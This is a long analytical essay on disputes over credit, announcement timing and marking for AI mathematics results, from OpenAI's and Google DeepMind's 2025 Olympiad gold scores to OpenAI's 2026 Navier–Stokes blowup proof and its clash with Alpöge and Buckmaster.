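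For the same reason, a Lean proof of problem 339 would have compiled in October 2025. Someone has to search the literature separately. Models are good at that, as Bubeck said, so a developer could ask one to list the earlier papers closest to each main idea and then have a specialist read the list. The specialist is still necessary because a method may have come from a paper on a different problem, where it had a different name.

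Credit is also hard to assign when nobody understands the proof. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta that the Riemann argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. According to Torres, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling its ideas to take years. Rubinstein's guide begins this work. Until more people have worked through the argument, mathematicians can be sure the theorem is true without knowing how many of the ideas were new or who first had the others.

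## The dispute over the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad results

The dispute over the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad results concerned when OpenAI announced its result and who had marked its answers. Hardly anyone disputed the proofs that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published after the competition. They are a few pages long and use school mathematics, so experts could read them in an evening.

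The Olympiad is a yearly contest for school students, and in 2025 it brought 630 of them to the Sunshine Coast in Queensland, Australia. On each of two days they had four and a half hours to solve three problems, each worth 7 marks. A gold medal took 35 of the 42 marks, and both companies reported exactly 35, with full marks on the first five problems and none on the sixth. Twenty-six students did better and 45 got the same score, according to Ernest Davis and Marcus (2025), in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*

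### From the closing ceremony to 28 July

Queensland is 17 hours ahead of California in July, so the closing ceremony on Saturday afternoon was late on Friday night for OpenAI's staff. This is why American reports put it on Friday. The ID number of each post on X encodes the time it was sent, so OpenAI's announcement can be dated to the minute.

| Queensland time | California time | Event |
|---|---|---|
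| Saturday 19 July, 8:25 am | Friday, 3:25 pm | A post on X shows a chat in which someone says that DeepMind has won gold |
| Saturday morning | Friday afternoon or evening | The Olympiad issues its closing-day statement |
| Saturday, late afternoon | Around midnight | Students receive their medals |
| Saturday, 5:50 pm | Saturday, 12:50 am | Alexander Wei of OpenAI announces a gold-medal score |
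| Saturday evening | Early Saturday morning | The closing party |
| Tuesday 22 July, by 2:51 am | Monday 21 July, by 9:51 am | Google DeepMind announces the same score |
| Monday 28 July | Monday 28 July | The date that organisers had requested, and that the start-up Harmonic planned to use |

OpenAI announced its result after the closing ceremony. sragavan99 (2025), an Australian who helped set and grade the problems, wrote in *IMO 2025* that the announcement came within an hour of the students receiving their medals. Noam Brown of OpenAI said it came at about 6 pm Queensland time. Some critics wrote online that OpenAI had announced before the closing ceremony, perhaps because they confused the ceremony with the closing party, which came later.

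Google announced its results about 57 hours after OpenAI. A participant in *OpenAI IMO Gold Medal* (Asher, 2025), a discussion on the Lean community's forum, noted that Harmonic was still waiting to announce its results.

### Who had agreed to wait

The companies' accounts seem to conflict because they describe different requests. Google was one of several companies that had arranged for the Olympiad to assess their answers. According to The Express Tribune, the Olympiad's judges certified those results and asked the companies to publish on 28 July. Mikhail Samin, a critic of OpenAI, said the companies had agreed at meetings with the organisers on 16 July to publish no earlier than 28 July.

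Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said the board had originally asked all AI labs to wait until independent experts had verified the results and the students had received their acclaim. He did not mention a date. He added, in a statement reproduced in Willison's *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, that Google had "now been given permission" to publish. Google therefore kept to the request as he described it, and announced a week before 28 July with the organisers' consent. The organisers probably allowed this because OpenAI's post had already defeated much of the purpose of waiting, though they don't seem to have given a reason.

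OpenAI was not part of this arrangement. Brown said that the Olympiad had emailed about two months earlier to invite the company to a version of the contest in Lean. He told TechCrunch, in an article republished by BusinessGhana (2025), that OpenAI declined because it was working on reasoning in ordinary language, and that it didn't know the Olympiad was running an ordinary-language test with Google. Once OpenAI knew its score, it contacted the Olympiad. Brown said that one board member asked it to wait until after the award ceremony, and that nobody asked it to wait longer.

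The report that organisers wanted companies to wait a week before announcing results comes partly from Joseph Myers, one of the coordinators who mark the students' work. On the evening of OpenAI's post, he wrote in *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025* (Jiang, 2025), another thread on the Lean forum, that he had spoken to the Olympiad's secretary general, Ria van Huffel, at the party. She was happy for him to say that the jury and coordinators generally thought it "rude and inappropriate" to announce so soon. Myers added that coordinators thought companies should wait at least a week after the ceremony. He said he wasn't speaking for the board, and he didn't say that anyone had told OpenAI about the one-week wait.

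These accounts can all be true. On the available evidence, OpenAI broke no agreement, because the only request it is known to have received was to wait for the ceremony to end. But it could easily have asked what the other companies had agreed to. The custom of waiting to announce results also predated 2025. Oliver Nash, a former member of the DeepMind team, says in *openai claiming gold medal results* (Jiang, 2025) that the team had committed in 2024 to say nothing until the competition was over.

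The organisers could have prevented much of the confusion by publishing a date for announcements. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* says there were no formal agreements or regulations for AI participation. Three weeks earlier, Myers had warned in Jiang's thread that teams in a hurry might announce results while many of the people who could comment were at the Olympiad or travelling home. Kevin Buzzard had emailed the organisers long before the contest to suggest an official Lean translation of the problems, but got no reply.

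OpenAI may also have known it had a rival, since the rumour of DeepMind's gold had been public for more than nine hours when Wei posted. If OpenAI believed the rumour, it would have expected Google to publish at any moment and had a strong reason to go first. However, nobody has shown that OpenAI's team saw the rumour, and the team had apparently asked about announcing before the ceremony took place. It may simply have wanted to publish as soon as it was allowed.

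### Who marked the answers

OpenAI hired three former Olympiad medallists, who each marked every proof and reached unanimous verdicts. Coordinators from the Olympiad marked Google's answers. Gregor Dolinar, the Olympiad's president, confirmed Google's score of 35 in a statement that Google released and Dawn (2025) quoted. He called the solutions clear, precise and mostly easy to follow.

Chen (2025) describes official marking in *IMO 2024 and 2025* from the point of view of a coordinator for problem 3. The coordinators first solve the problem themselves and write a marking scheme, which sets how many marks each kind of partial progress earns. They and the leaders of the national teams both read the students' scripts, then meet to agree on a score. The scheme for problem 3 was so harsh that Chen several times had to ask the head of his group to come over and confirm its strictness to a leader.

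The marking schemes are confidential, so OpenAI's medallists presumably marked without them. Thang Luong, who led Google's project, told TechCrunch that no evaluation made without the official guideline could support a claim to gold. This goes too far, because a complete and correct proof should get 7 marks under any sensible scheme. The scheme matters when a proof has a gap and markers have to decide whether to deduct one mark or five.

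However, OpenAI's score was exactly the gold threshold, so losing a single mark on any of the five answers would have meant silver. The answers were also terse and oddly written. One participant in Jiang's thread couldn't understand them and thought the score would depend on how charitable the marker was. The medallists OpenAI had hired as markers may have been as strict as the official coordinators, but outsiders had no way to compare the two groups.

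Google's marking was more official, but how much more is uncertain. Sragavan99, a grader, called claims of "officially graded" solutions "misrepresentations at best", because consulting a couple of coordinators is different from using a process that everyone in charge has endorsed. Sragavan99 and *a brief perspective from an imo coordinator* both described company staff carrying laptops around after the ceremony and asking coordinators to mark answers on the spot, but neither named the company. Dolinar's confirmation is good evidence that the Olympiad approved Google's result, but it doesn't establish that the answers went through the same process as the students' scripts.

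### What the Olympiad could not confirm

Dolinar also said that the Olympiad "cannot validate the methods", including how much computing power the companies used, whether people had helped, and whether anyone could reproduce the results. It could say only that a correct proof is valid whoever produces it. The organisers had apparently written the statement hours before OpenAI posted, since the full text, which a participant copied into Jiang's thread, mentions an event "later this morning". The Sizzle's *World student math competition disses OpenAI over AI claims* (2025) nevertheless treated the warning as a rebuke to OpenAI. The warning followed a passage about companies that had tested their models privately at the Olympiad, so it applied to Google too. Davis and Marcus seem to go beyond the statement when they write that Google's model ran under the Olympiad's supervision.

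Small changes to the conditions can make the contest much easier. The mathematician Terence Tao imagined a team leader who gives six students extra time, lets them work together, and then submits only the best answer to each question. Both companies did something comparable to letting students work together. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Brown said that OpenAI had scaled up "parallel compute". Google's model explored several possible solutions at once, and Google had also given it a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general hints. Neither model used the internet or other tools.

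Tao declined to comment on any self-reported result whose method the company hadn't disclosed before the contest. Davis and Marcus read this as a refusal to acknowledge OpenAI, but Tao said he wasn't referring to any single result.

Companies could also decide after the contest whether to mention that they had taken part. Buzzard raised this in June, pointing out that nobody knew who would enter and then keep quiet about a poor score. Students' scores on each problem are published, including zeros. If ten companies tried the problems and only those with gold-level scores announced them, the public would overestimate what AI could do, much as it does when a developer publishes only its best benchmark scores.

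### The published proofs

Both companies put their proofs online, so others could check the most important question, whether they were correct. Davis and Marcus judged both sets of answers to problems 1 to 5 correct, but thought three of OpenAI's were significantly worse than Google's. On problem 2, a geometry question, Google's model gave the kind of argument a student would, while OpenAI's turned the problem into algebra and worked through more than 300 lines of it. A reader who replied to *a brief perspective from an imo coordinator* checked both companies' answers to problems 1, 4 and 5, and believed each contained a valid proof. None of these readers found an error, and there seem to be no later reports of one.

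OpenAI's team considered having ChatGPT rewrite the proofs in a more readable style but posted the originals for transparency. That was the right decision, even though it made the company look worse. Wei and his colleagues told Sequoia Capital that the model returned "no answer" on problem 6. This was better than giving a confident false proof.

### What OpenAI gained by going first

For 57 hours, OpenAI was the only company that had announced a gold-medal score. Willison wrote that OpenAI had beaten Google "to the punch in terms of publicity". Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) noted that OpenAI had released its results first, although only Google had officially entered.

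The two companies had the same score on the same problems, so comparing their press coverage would give a fair idea of how much announcing first helped, although Google's official marking would complicate the comparison. Nobody seems to have compared the coverage. The advantage probably faded fast, since most of the time between the two announcements fell on a weekend and many reports from 21 July onwards covered both companies.

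The early announcement harmed OpenAI mostly by damaging its reputation among mathematicians. Buzzard called it "quite distasteful" in Justin Asher's thread. Asher and Jason Rute, both regular participants in the forum, proposed that, out of respect for the students, it stop discussing OpenAI's model until the other companies had announced. So some of the people best qualified to assess the result put off discussing it. There is no sign that OpenAI lost customers because of the announcement.

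The students lost some attention too. Sragavan99 complained that the press had focused on AI when it would otherwise have covered their achievements. The press would probably not have run many of those stories about a school mathematics contest alone, but the students could reasonably have expected more than an hour before a company drew attention to AI.

OpenAI's lead was also poor evidence of ability. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems happened to be no harder than those AI could already solve, while the sixth was far harder. Within days, two researchers reported solving the same five problems with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a publicly available model, though they had to give it hints on two.

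### The programming contests of 2025

The International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, began in Bolivia about a week later. Ben Burton cited the "immense backlash" at the mathematics contest as a cautionary tale to its international committee, according to the minutes (IOI, 2025). One AI company was due to compete on site and two remotely, starting an hour after the students, and none of them had signed an agreement.

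The committee had draft rules by 28 July:

- No company could publish before 19:30 Bolivian time on 9 August, exactly a week after the closing ceremony began.
- The Olympiad had to approve each announcement, and companies could not mention one another.
- A company on site could say that staff had verified that there was no meaningful human help. A remote one had to say that nobody had verified this.
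- The Olympiad asked every company to describe any human involvement in as much detail as possible.

These rules dealt with most of what had gone wrong in Australia, and everyone had the same deadline, to the minute. The ban on mentioning rivals also made it harder for a company to present its result as a victory over them. One weakness was that the Olympiad approved the announcements of AI companies that were paying it "substantial" but undisclosed sums. The committee also planned to apologise to the national delegations for not being open about the AI competition.

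OpenAI announced on 11 August that it had a gold-medal score in the remote category, two days after the embargo ended. The ICPC World Finals, a programming contest for university teams, took place on 4 September. OpenAI and Google both announced their results on 17 September, so they could compete over their scores instead of over who had announced first. OpenAI reported solving all 12 problems, and Google reported solving 10.

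### Arrangements in 2026

The president of the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) wanted an AI contest in 2026 that would be "more proper and formal", according to the IOI's *Minutes of 9 February to 13 February Meetings* (2026). The committee had not yet agreed to hold one, but it set up a working group. One member stressed that a clear plan had to be ready by June.

The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence, a different contest, did write rules in advance. IOAI (2026) set aside two six-hour windows during its event of 2 to 8 August, with three problems in each. Companies had to register beforehand and received each set of problems when the matching student round began. Each ran its own model and submitted the output to Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, which scored every entry the same way. Companies couldn't publish the problems until a date the organisers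 had set. Automatic scoring avoids the argument over markers, but it doesn't suit a contest where people have to read proofs.

The 2026 Mathematical Olympiad ran from 10 to 21 July in Shanghai, with exams on 15 and 16 July, according to Australian Maths Trust's *Australia’s brightest young mathematicians compete on the world stage in Shanghai* (2026). AI companies received the problems only after the students had finished, had a fixed time to answer, and submitted their solutions to the organisers for marking. GMA Network's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest* reports that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, were the first to announce results, and that both said they had received full marks. Xiaohongshu said that the rules strictly prohibited human help, but it is unclear whether anyone checked.

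It is also unclear whether the Olympiad set an announcement date. Huawei made its announcement on a Wednesday, which must have been either 22 or 29 July, one or eight days after the event ended. Only 29 July would fit the week's wait that coordinators had wanted in 2025.

By then, companies had less to gain from announcing their results first. Deedy Das, an investor, said that he had given the problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot and the start-up Axiom Math, and that all four had scored 42 out of 42. Only seven of the 666 students got a perfect score. Das's test was unofficial, but it suggests that a perfect score no longer set any company apart.

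## The dispute over the 2026 Navier–Stokes proof

In the summer of 2026, two groups using AI were close to solving related problems about fluids. Organisers of the Mathematical Olympiad could ask companies to wait before announcing results, but nobody could set a date for these two groups. One was a pair of mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who describe their work as a personal project, and the other was a team at OpenAI. Both groups' proofs were correct, but they proved different theorems, and much of the argument over credit depends on whether an outside force acts on the fluid.

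### Forced and unforced fluids

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid:

∂ₜ*u* + (*u*·∇)*u* + ∇*p* = Δ*u* + *f*, with ∇·*u* = 0

Here *u* is the velocity at each point, *p* is the pressure, and *f* is an outside force such as gravity or a propeller. The term Δ*u* represents viscosity, the internal friction that makes honey flow slowly. The condition ∇·*u* = 0 means the fluid can't be compressed. Removing the viscosity term gives the Euler equations.

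A fluid "blows up", or develops a singularity, if its speed grows without limit in a finite time. Nobody knew whether this could happen to a flow that starts out smooth. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a proof of any one of four statements. Statements A and B are that an unforced fluid always stays smooth, in infinite space or in a space that repeats periodically. Statements C and D are that a fluid can break down in those settings if a smooth force is allowed to act on it. OpenAI proved C and D.

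Allowing any force would make the problem trivial. Anyone can write down a velocity that blows up, put it into the equation, and define the force as whatever is left over. That force will usually become infinite too. The hard part is finding a flow in which the other terms grow without limit but cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth.

OpenAI's solution is a vortex that spirals inwards as it stretches along its axis. *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (Lei and Ren, 2026) describes a version whose size depends on a number *λ* that shrinks to zero. The vortex's core has a radius proportional to *λ*, a length proportional to *λ*^(1−*δ*) and a speed proportional to *λ*^(−1−*δ*), where *δ* is less than 1/200. When *λ* falls to a tenth, the speed rises about tenfold and the volume falls about a thousandfold. Kinetic energy depends on volume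 times speed squared, so the core's energy falls to about a tenth. The speed can therefore become infinite while the energy stays finite.

Proving C leaves open the possibility that A is true, because a fluid might blow up only when a force pushes it. According to Scientific American, most experts leave the force out when they state the problem because they assume it doesn't affect whether a blowup happens. Some of them may feel that OpenAI solved the less interesting half, but the Clay Institute had included both halves in the problem from the start.

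### The method both groups built on

Both groups relied heavily on the work of Luis Martínez-Zoroa, a mathematician at CUNEF University, and Diego Córdoba of Madrid's Institute for Mathematical Sciences, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Most researchers looked for singularities by simulating a promising flow on a computer and then proving that the numerical errors were small enough. In his 2021 doctoral thesis, which Córdoba supervised, Martínez-Zoroa developed a method that needed no computer. By 2023, he and Córdoba had proved that the Euler equations can blow up under a rough force.

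Laín-Sanclemente (2026), who has collaborated with both men, explains the method in *Notes for a seminar on vortex layer cascades*. They build a flow from an infinite sequence of layers, each much smaller and more finely rippled than the one before. The force introduces each layer, the previous layer makes it grow, and it then makes the next one grow. Each step takes far less time than the last, so infinitely many fit into a finite time.

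Solving the equations exactly for each layer would be at least as hard as the original problem. Mathematicians therefore ignore the smallest terms and let the force make up for the errors, which reduces the motion of each layer to a few much simpler equations. The accumulated errors can make the force rough. One remedy is to add smaller layers that cancel the roughest errors, then more layers to cancel what remains. If the number of corrections goes to infinity as the blowup approaches, the force can become smooth.

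By 2024, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already proved blowup with a smooth force in one case, that of a fluid seeping through a porous material such as sand. A follow-up, *Extending the Córdoba-Martínez-Zoroa IPM Blow-Up to Uniformly Space-Time Smooth Forcing* (September 2026), credits them in its title. With Fan Zheng, they had also proved blowup for a version of Navier–Stokes with weakened friction and a rough force. The remaining task, which was still very hard, was to prove blowup with a smooth force for Euler and then for Navier–Stokes itself.

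Charles Fefferman, who wrote the Clay Institute's description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa were the heroes of the story. Buckmaster wrote that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on recent Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called OpenAI's strategy closely related to that of Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Zheng, and noted that OpenAI's paper cites them. However, the main text of OpenAI's announcement, which far more people will have read than the paper's references, names Alpöge and Buckmaster but neither Córdoba nor Martínez-Zoroa.

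### From 15 August to 8 September

The dates below come mostly from the statement that Buckmaster published on 7 September and from OpenAI's own account the next day.

| Date in 2026 | Alpöge and Buckmaster | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August | Prove that the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth force | |
| 22 August | Verify the proof in Lean | |
| 28 August | | Starts training a new internal model |
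| Tuesday 1 September | | Hears a rumour that two Millennium Prize problems have been solved, and tries its model on all the open ones |
| Thursday 3 September | Buckmaster emails a mathematician at OpenAI about the rumour | The mathematician replies that details would help to avoid competing, and offers computing power |
| Friday 4 September | Buckmaster puts off a meeting until the following week | Asks to meet that day |
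| Saturday 5 September | | Its agents finish a Navier–Stokes proof, about 88 hours after the first ones started |
| Sunday 6 September | Buckmaster speaks to OpenAI twice | Completes the Lean version, which took another 17 hours |
| Monday 7 September, just before midnight | Release three results and Buckmaster's statement | |
| Tuesday 8 September | | Publishes its proof about 12 hours later |

OpenAI's times are consistent with each other. For the agents to finish on Saturday and the Lean version to be ready on Sunday, the first agents must have started on Tuesday afternoon or evening. Buckmaster's email therefore can't have prompted the project, which was already at least a day old when he sent it. If he quoted the reply in full, it didn't mention that OpenAI was working on the same family of problems, but the person who wrote it may not have known.

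It is less clear when OpenAI began to concentrate on Navier–Stokes. At first its agents worked on every open Millennium problem and a few easier problems. Nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours proving that the Euler equations can blow up with no force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof to work from.

If the Euler agents started at the same time as the others, they finished between Thursday evening and early Friday, shortly after Buckmaster's email. The email didn't name a problem, but he is an expert on fluids, so a reader could have guessed it. OpenAI says the Euler proof made Navier–Stokes look like the most promising problem, which is reason enough to work on it. Nothing public shows that the people directing the agents had heard about the email.

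The group that solved Navier–Stokes had about 10,000 agents working at once. They exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens. If all of them ran for the remaining 38 hours, they used about 76 times as many agent-hours as the Euler proof. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine. That is several times the Clay prize, which OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim.

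Bubeck had told Alpöge by text that the proof needed "very little human input". This was true of the mathematics at most. OpenAI's staff probably contributed few of the mathematical ideas, since Bubeck later said that nobody on the team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics. But by OpenAI's own account, they chose the problems, gave different versions to different groups, moved agents around, and replaced the model with a better-trained one midway. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect each group's best ideas and pass them on.

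### What the rumour gave away

Both sides agree that a rumour set off OpenAI's effort. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that after hearing about Anthropic's models, "We were curious if ours could do it too", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The rumour was wrong, since Alpöge and Buckmaster had solved Euler rather than Navier–Stokes, but it led to a real Navier–Stokes proof in under five days. OpenAI learned of the mistake only during the calls on 6 September.

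Buckmaster suspected that OpenAI had also learned which approach he and Alpöge were using. The two had quietly chosen to work with a smooth force, and he knew of almost nobody else doing so. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career* quoted him as saying that hearing the word "forced" from OpenAI was "a bright red flag". Knowing their approach could have saved OpenAI a great deal of searching. Alpöge had also received warnings that someone had passed information about their progress to the company.

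OpenAI could have found the approach without a tip. It gave statements A and B to some agents and C and D to others, so some agents were going to try a forced blowup. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had been posting papers about forced blowups for years. A model asked to prove statement C would probably have found those papers early. Both groups' use of a force is therefore weak evidence of a leak.

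The Euler result also suggests that OpenAI didn't know the pair's plan. A team that knew it would probably have started with forced Euler, whereas OpenAI's agents proved the unforced version. Buckmaster says that, according to OpenAI's team, the work began with the unforced problem. But OpenAI hasn't published whether the rumour included any details of the method, or who passed it on. Its internal messages from 1 September could probably settle this.

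OpenAI's descriptions of how similar the methods were don't quite match. Altman said that the approaches appeared to be different. Bubeck told reporters that the model had solved Euler by totally different means. However, *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, in Scientific American, reported that the model's Navier–Stokes solution followed a method similar to the pair's.

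Both descriptions have some basis, because OpenAI's construction seems to draw on both layer cascades and self-similar solutions, in which a flow keeps its shape as it shrinks. Laín-Sanclemente contrasts the two approaches and lists both OpenAI and the pair among the users of cascades. But the proof that Lei and Ren set out has a nearly self-similar vortex at its centre. That vortex alone would require an infinite force, so OpenAI's construction adds rapid oscillations at ever smaller scales, whose average effect cancels the part of the force that would become infinite.

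### The calls of 6 September

Bubeck first texted Alpöge, believing that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster had also solved Navier–Stokes. Bubeck offered to share the proof and the prompts, and wrote, "All the academic accolades for this historic result goes to you and Tristan", according to TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*. Buckmaster then spoke twice to Bubeck and another OpenAI mathematician. Alpöge wasn't on the calls.

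According to Buckmaster, OpenAI made two proposals. In the first, the pair would publish their Euler result and let OpenAI publish the Navier–Stokes proof the next day. In the second, Buckmaster alone would write a paper, once the Euler result was out, presenting the Navier–Stokes proof and acknowledging OpenAI's model. He says Bubeck twice said he wanted Alpöge removed from authorship. Buckmaster turned down both proposals.

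Bubeck denies ever asking to remove Alpöge as an author of his own work. He says they were discussing a rewrite of OpenAI's proof with Buckmaster as lead author, and that he said "it would be simpler if Levent was not an Anthropic employee". He thought it inappropriate for a competitor's employee to be an author of OpenAI's work. He also says he couldn't treat Alpöge as an independent academic because the pair had admitted using internal Anthropic models for their Euler proof.

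The two men may be describing the same remarks. Buckmaster's statement doesn't specify which paper Bubeck meant, but the complaint comes straight after the proposal about the Navier–Stokes paper. If that was the paper, OpenAI wasn't trying to take away credit that Alpöge had earned, because he hadn't worked on its proof. Buckmaster hadn't worked on it either, so the offer was strange. It would have put one collaborator's name on a famous result that neither of them had proved and left the other out because of his employer.

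Buckmaster and Bubeck agree more closely about the most quoted remark. Buckmaster says that when he threatened to go public, Bubeck replied, "Why would you ruin your career?", which he took as a threat. Bubeck says he was responding to a threat to take unfounded accusations to the press, and that he asked why anyone would risk their career over them. He apologised for "this extremely poor choice of words" and says he withdrew the remark on the spot. Whatever he meant, Bubeck was a senior researcher at a company that had just offered Buckmaster a share in a historic result, and he should have expected the remark to sound threatening.

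Altman wrote that Bubeck and his colleagues had acted with "integrity and generosity throughout". He had spent much of the weekend talking to the team, but neither side says he was on the calls, so his support adds little evidence about what anyone said there. TNW noted that no independent process had tested either account. The text message is the best available evidence because Bubeck confirmed it was real. It shows that OpenAI wanted to give the pair a great deal of credit, at least while it believed they had their own proof.

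### Whether the pair's drafts helped train the model

Buckmaster says he and Alpöge put all their drafts into Codex throughout the project. On the calls, he asked whether OpenAI's internal model had been able to read those sessions or been trained on them. OpenAI told him the model didn't look up user data, but he says he got no answer about training.

OpenAI later wrote that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen any of the pair's work before its release, and that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It said it could not rule out that data from the pair's use of its products, with identifying details removed, had helped improve its models, but it called this unlikely.

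That could mean that the pair's sessions, along with many other people's, made the model slightly better at mathematics in general, which few mathematicians would call theft. It could instead mean that the model learned a particular argument from an unpublished draft, which would be much more serious.

OpenAI's new model could have been trained on the pair's drafts, because the pair had their Euler proof on 15 August and OpenAI started training the model on 28 August. The results make this less likely, since a model that had learned the Euler proof would probably have reproduced something like it, and OpenAI's agents proved a different theorem. The drafts could still have contained useful ideas about Navier–Stokes, because the pair were working on a version of that problem too.

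Noam Brown, also of OpenAI, wrote that nobody had looked at the pair's prompts and that the model ran on high-security computers without live access to the web. If so, the agents couldn't have looked up the drafts during the run, but this doesn't show what the model saw in training. Brown also acknowledged that OpenAI used to monitor only models in use, not those under evaluation, and that no monitoring system had caught an earlier incident involving a hijacked German wiki.

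Axios reported that, by default, OpenAI doesn't train on what its business customers type, and that people with personal accounts can opt out. Neither side seems to have published which kind of account the pair had or how they had set it up. If their account was excluded from training and OpenAI followed its own rules, then OpenAI did not train on what they typed. The agents' logs would also help, because they might show how the proof developed from published papers.

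Until then, a mathematician with an unpublished proof has good reason to check her settings before asking an AI company's model for help. Buckmaster was paying OpenAI a large bill from his research funds while the company worked on the same family of problems with far more computing power than he could buy.

### Who was first

OpenAI acknowledged the pair's priority on forced Euler, so there was never much dispute about who proved which theorem first.

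| Theorem | Proved by | Found | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euler can blow up with a smooth force | Alpöge and Buckmaster | 15 August | 7 September |
| Euler can blow up with no force | OpenAI | By 5 September | 8 September |
| Navier–Stokes can blow up with a smooth force | OpenAI | 5 September | 8 September |
| Navier–Stokes can blow up with no force | Alpöge and Buckmaster | Not stated | November |

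OpenAI's Euler theorem is stronger than the pair's because it proves blowup with no external force, and zero force counts as a smooth force. It came about three weeks later, however. A headline that credits only one side with "the Euler blowup" therefore omits either the pair's earlier result or OpenAI's stronger one.

The last row comes from Lei and Ren, who cite the 20 November version of a preprint by Alpöge and Buckmaster. Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis the same day. If the starting flow in the preprint's theorem meets the Clay Institute's conditions, the theorem disproves statement A and also gives a separate proof of C. Alpöge and Buckmaster would then have solved the version of the problem that most experts had in mind, eleven weeks after OpenAI solved the forced version.

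Lei and Ren also found that if the fluid is already moving, the force in OpenAI's theorem can be arbitrarily weak and the flow will still blow up. The blowup therefore comes from the fluid's own motion rather than from a strong external force, which makes it harder to dismiss the forced version as a loophole. An unforced proof was still worth having because the force, however weak, is not zero.

### What the hurry cost

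The pair had meant to spend weeks turning their AI-generated proofs into readable papers. Buckmaster called the first proof that Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read". After the Lean check on 22 August, they worked around the clock to understand it. Sixteen days later, knowing that OpenAI was about to publish, they released what they had. Buckmaster said that one of the papers, on the Euler equations, "can only be described as AI slop", and apologised.

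They withheld a fourth result, on Navier–Stokes with weakened friction, because its Lean verification hadn't finished. A computer had confirmed the results they did release, though people would struggle to read them. Putting computer verification ahead of readability was probably right, although it left much of the work to readers.

Later papers have started to correct this. The porous-media paper came out the same month, and *Finite-Time Singularity Formation for the Three-Dimensional Euler Equations* (2026) followed in November. Other papers credit both to Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu.

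OpenAI published the Navier–Stokes proof three days after its agents found it. In May, it had sent its proof about distances between points to outside mathematicians before announcing that result, but it has not described any such review of the Navier–Stokes proof, though it offered to let Buckmaster and Alpöge see it. OpenAI had told Buckmaster that the proof was about 100 pages long. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026), half of an exposition of the proof by Lei and Ren, gives the length of the published manuscript as 166 pages.

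OpenAI had less reason to hurry after the calls, because by Sunday evening it knew that the pair hadn't solved the prize problem. It could have taken two weeks to find readers, credit Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa prominently in the announcement, and work out what to say about user data. Another team might have solved the problem in that time, but no known rival was that close. By Tuesday morning waiting had become harder, because Buckmaster's accusations were public and silence would have looked bad.

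The pair published their Euler result and OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes result the next day, the order OpenAI had proposed and Buckmaster had refused. A short agreed delay would have given both sides time to prepare their papers, but it would have required Buckmaster to trust the company. It isn't surprising that he didn't, since he had heard that its project began when news of his own work got out.

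The dispute also took attention away from the mathematics. Buckmaster had planned to use his announcement to call for an unhurried discussion among mathematicians of how to train students and assign credit, now that a person and a model could do so much in a month, but he ended up writing mainly about phone calls. Martínez-Zoroa told Quanta Magazine that it would have been nice to do this himself, but that he was very happy for Buckmaster.

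Quick publication also helped other mathematicians, who could start work at once on two theorems that nobody seriously doubts. By October, *Finite-time blowup of the Euler equation without forcing* (2026) was citing OpenAI's Euler proof section by section. It identified the file by a digital fingerprint, a code that changes if anyone alters the document. This is a sensible precaution because a company can replace a paper on its own website.

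### Independent work on the proof

Lei and Ren, of Fudan University in Shanghai, published their simplified proof on 27 November, 80 days after OpenAI's announcement. Their proof is more useful than another computer check because it shows that people outside OpenAI understand the argument well enough to change it. They removed three stages from their earlier account of the construction and replaced an infinite series of corrections with a finite procedure.

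They also identified two of OpenAI's ideas that they kept. One balances five running totals, which track quantities such as the flow's momentum and energy, so that changing the vortex in one region doesn't disturb it elsewhere. The other gives conditions under which two families of oscillations can together cancel the unwanted part of the force. This is good evidence that the model did more than apply the published method with a lot of computing power, though it doesn't settle where every idea came from.

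### The Clay Institute's position

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that the institute's process for judging solutions was deliberately unhurried. The institute will wait at least two years before validating the solution, according to Europa Press' *Instituto Clay valorará si la solución al problema de Navier-Stokes depende* (2026), so a decision can't come before September 2028.

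Under the prize rules, the institute must also consider whether a solution depends crucially on insights others had already published. It can mention those people in the prize citation or recommend that they share the award. theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user who quoted the rule, imagined the prize going to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, since the institute can't give it to an AI. This is more plausible than it sounds, because OpenAI doesn't want the money and its paper cites their work.

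Alpöge and Buckmaster have a weaker claim to a share in the prize for OpenAI's proof. Their Euler papers came out 12 hours before the proof, but two days after OpenAI's agents finished it. If OpenAI is right that nobody there saw their work, the proof can't have depended on it. Their unforced theorem is a separate matter, and the institute hasn't said publicly how it would treat a second solution.

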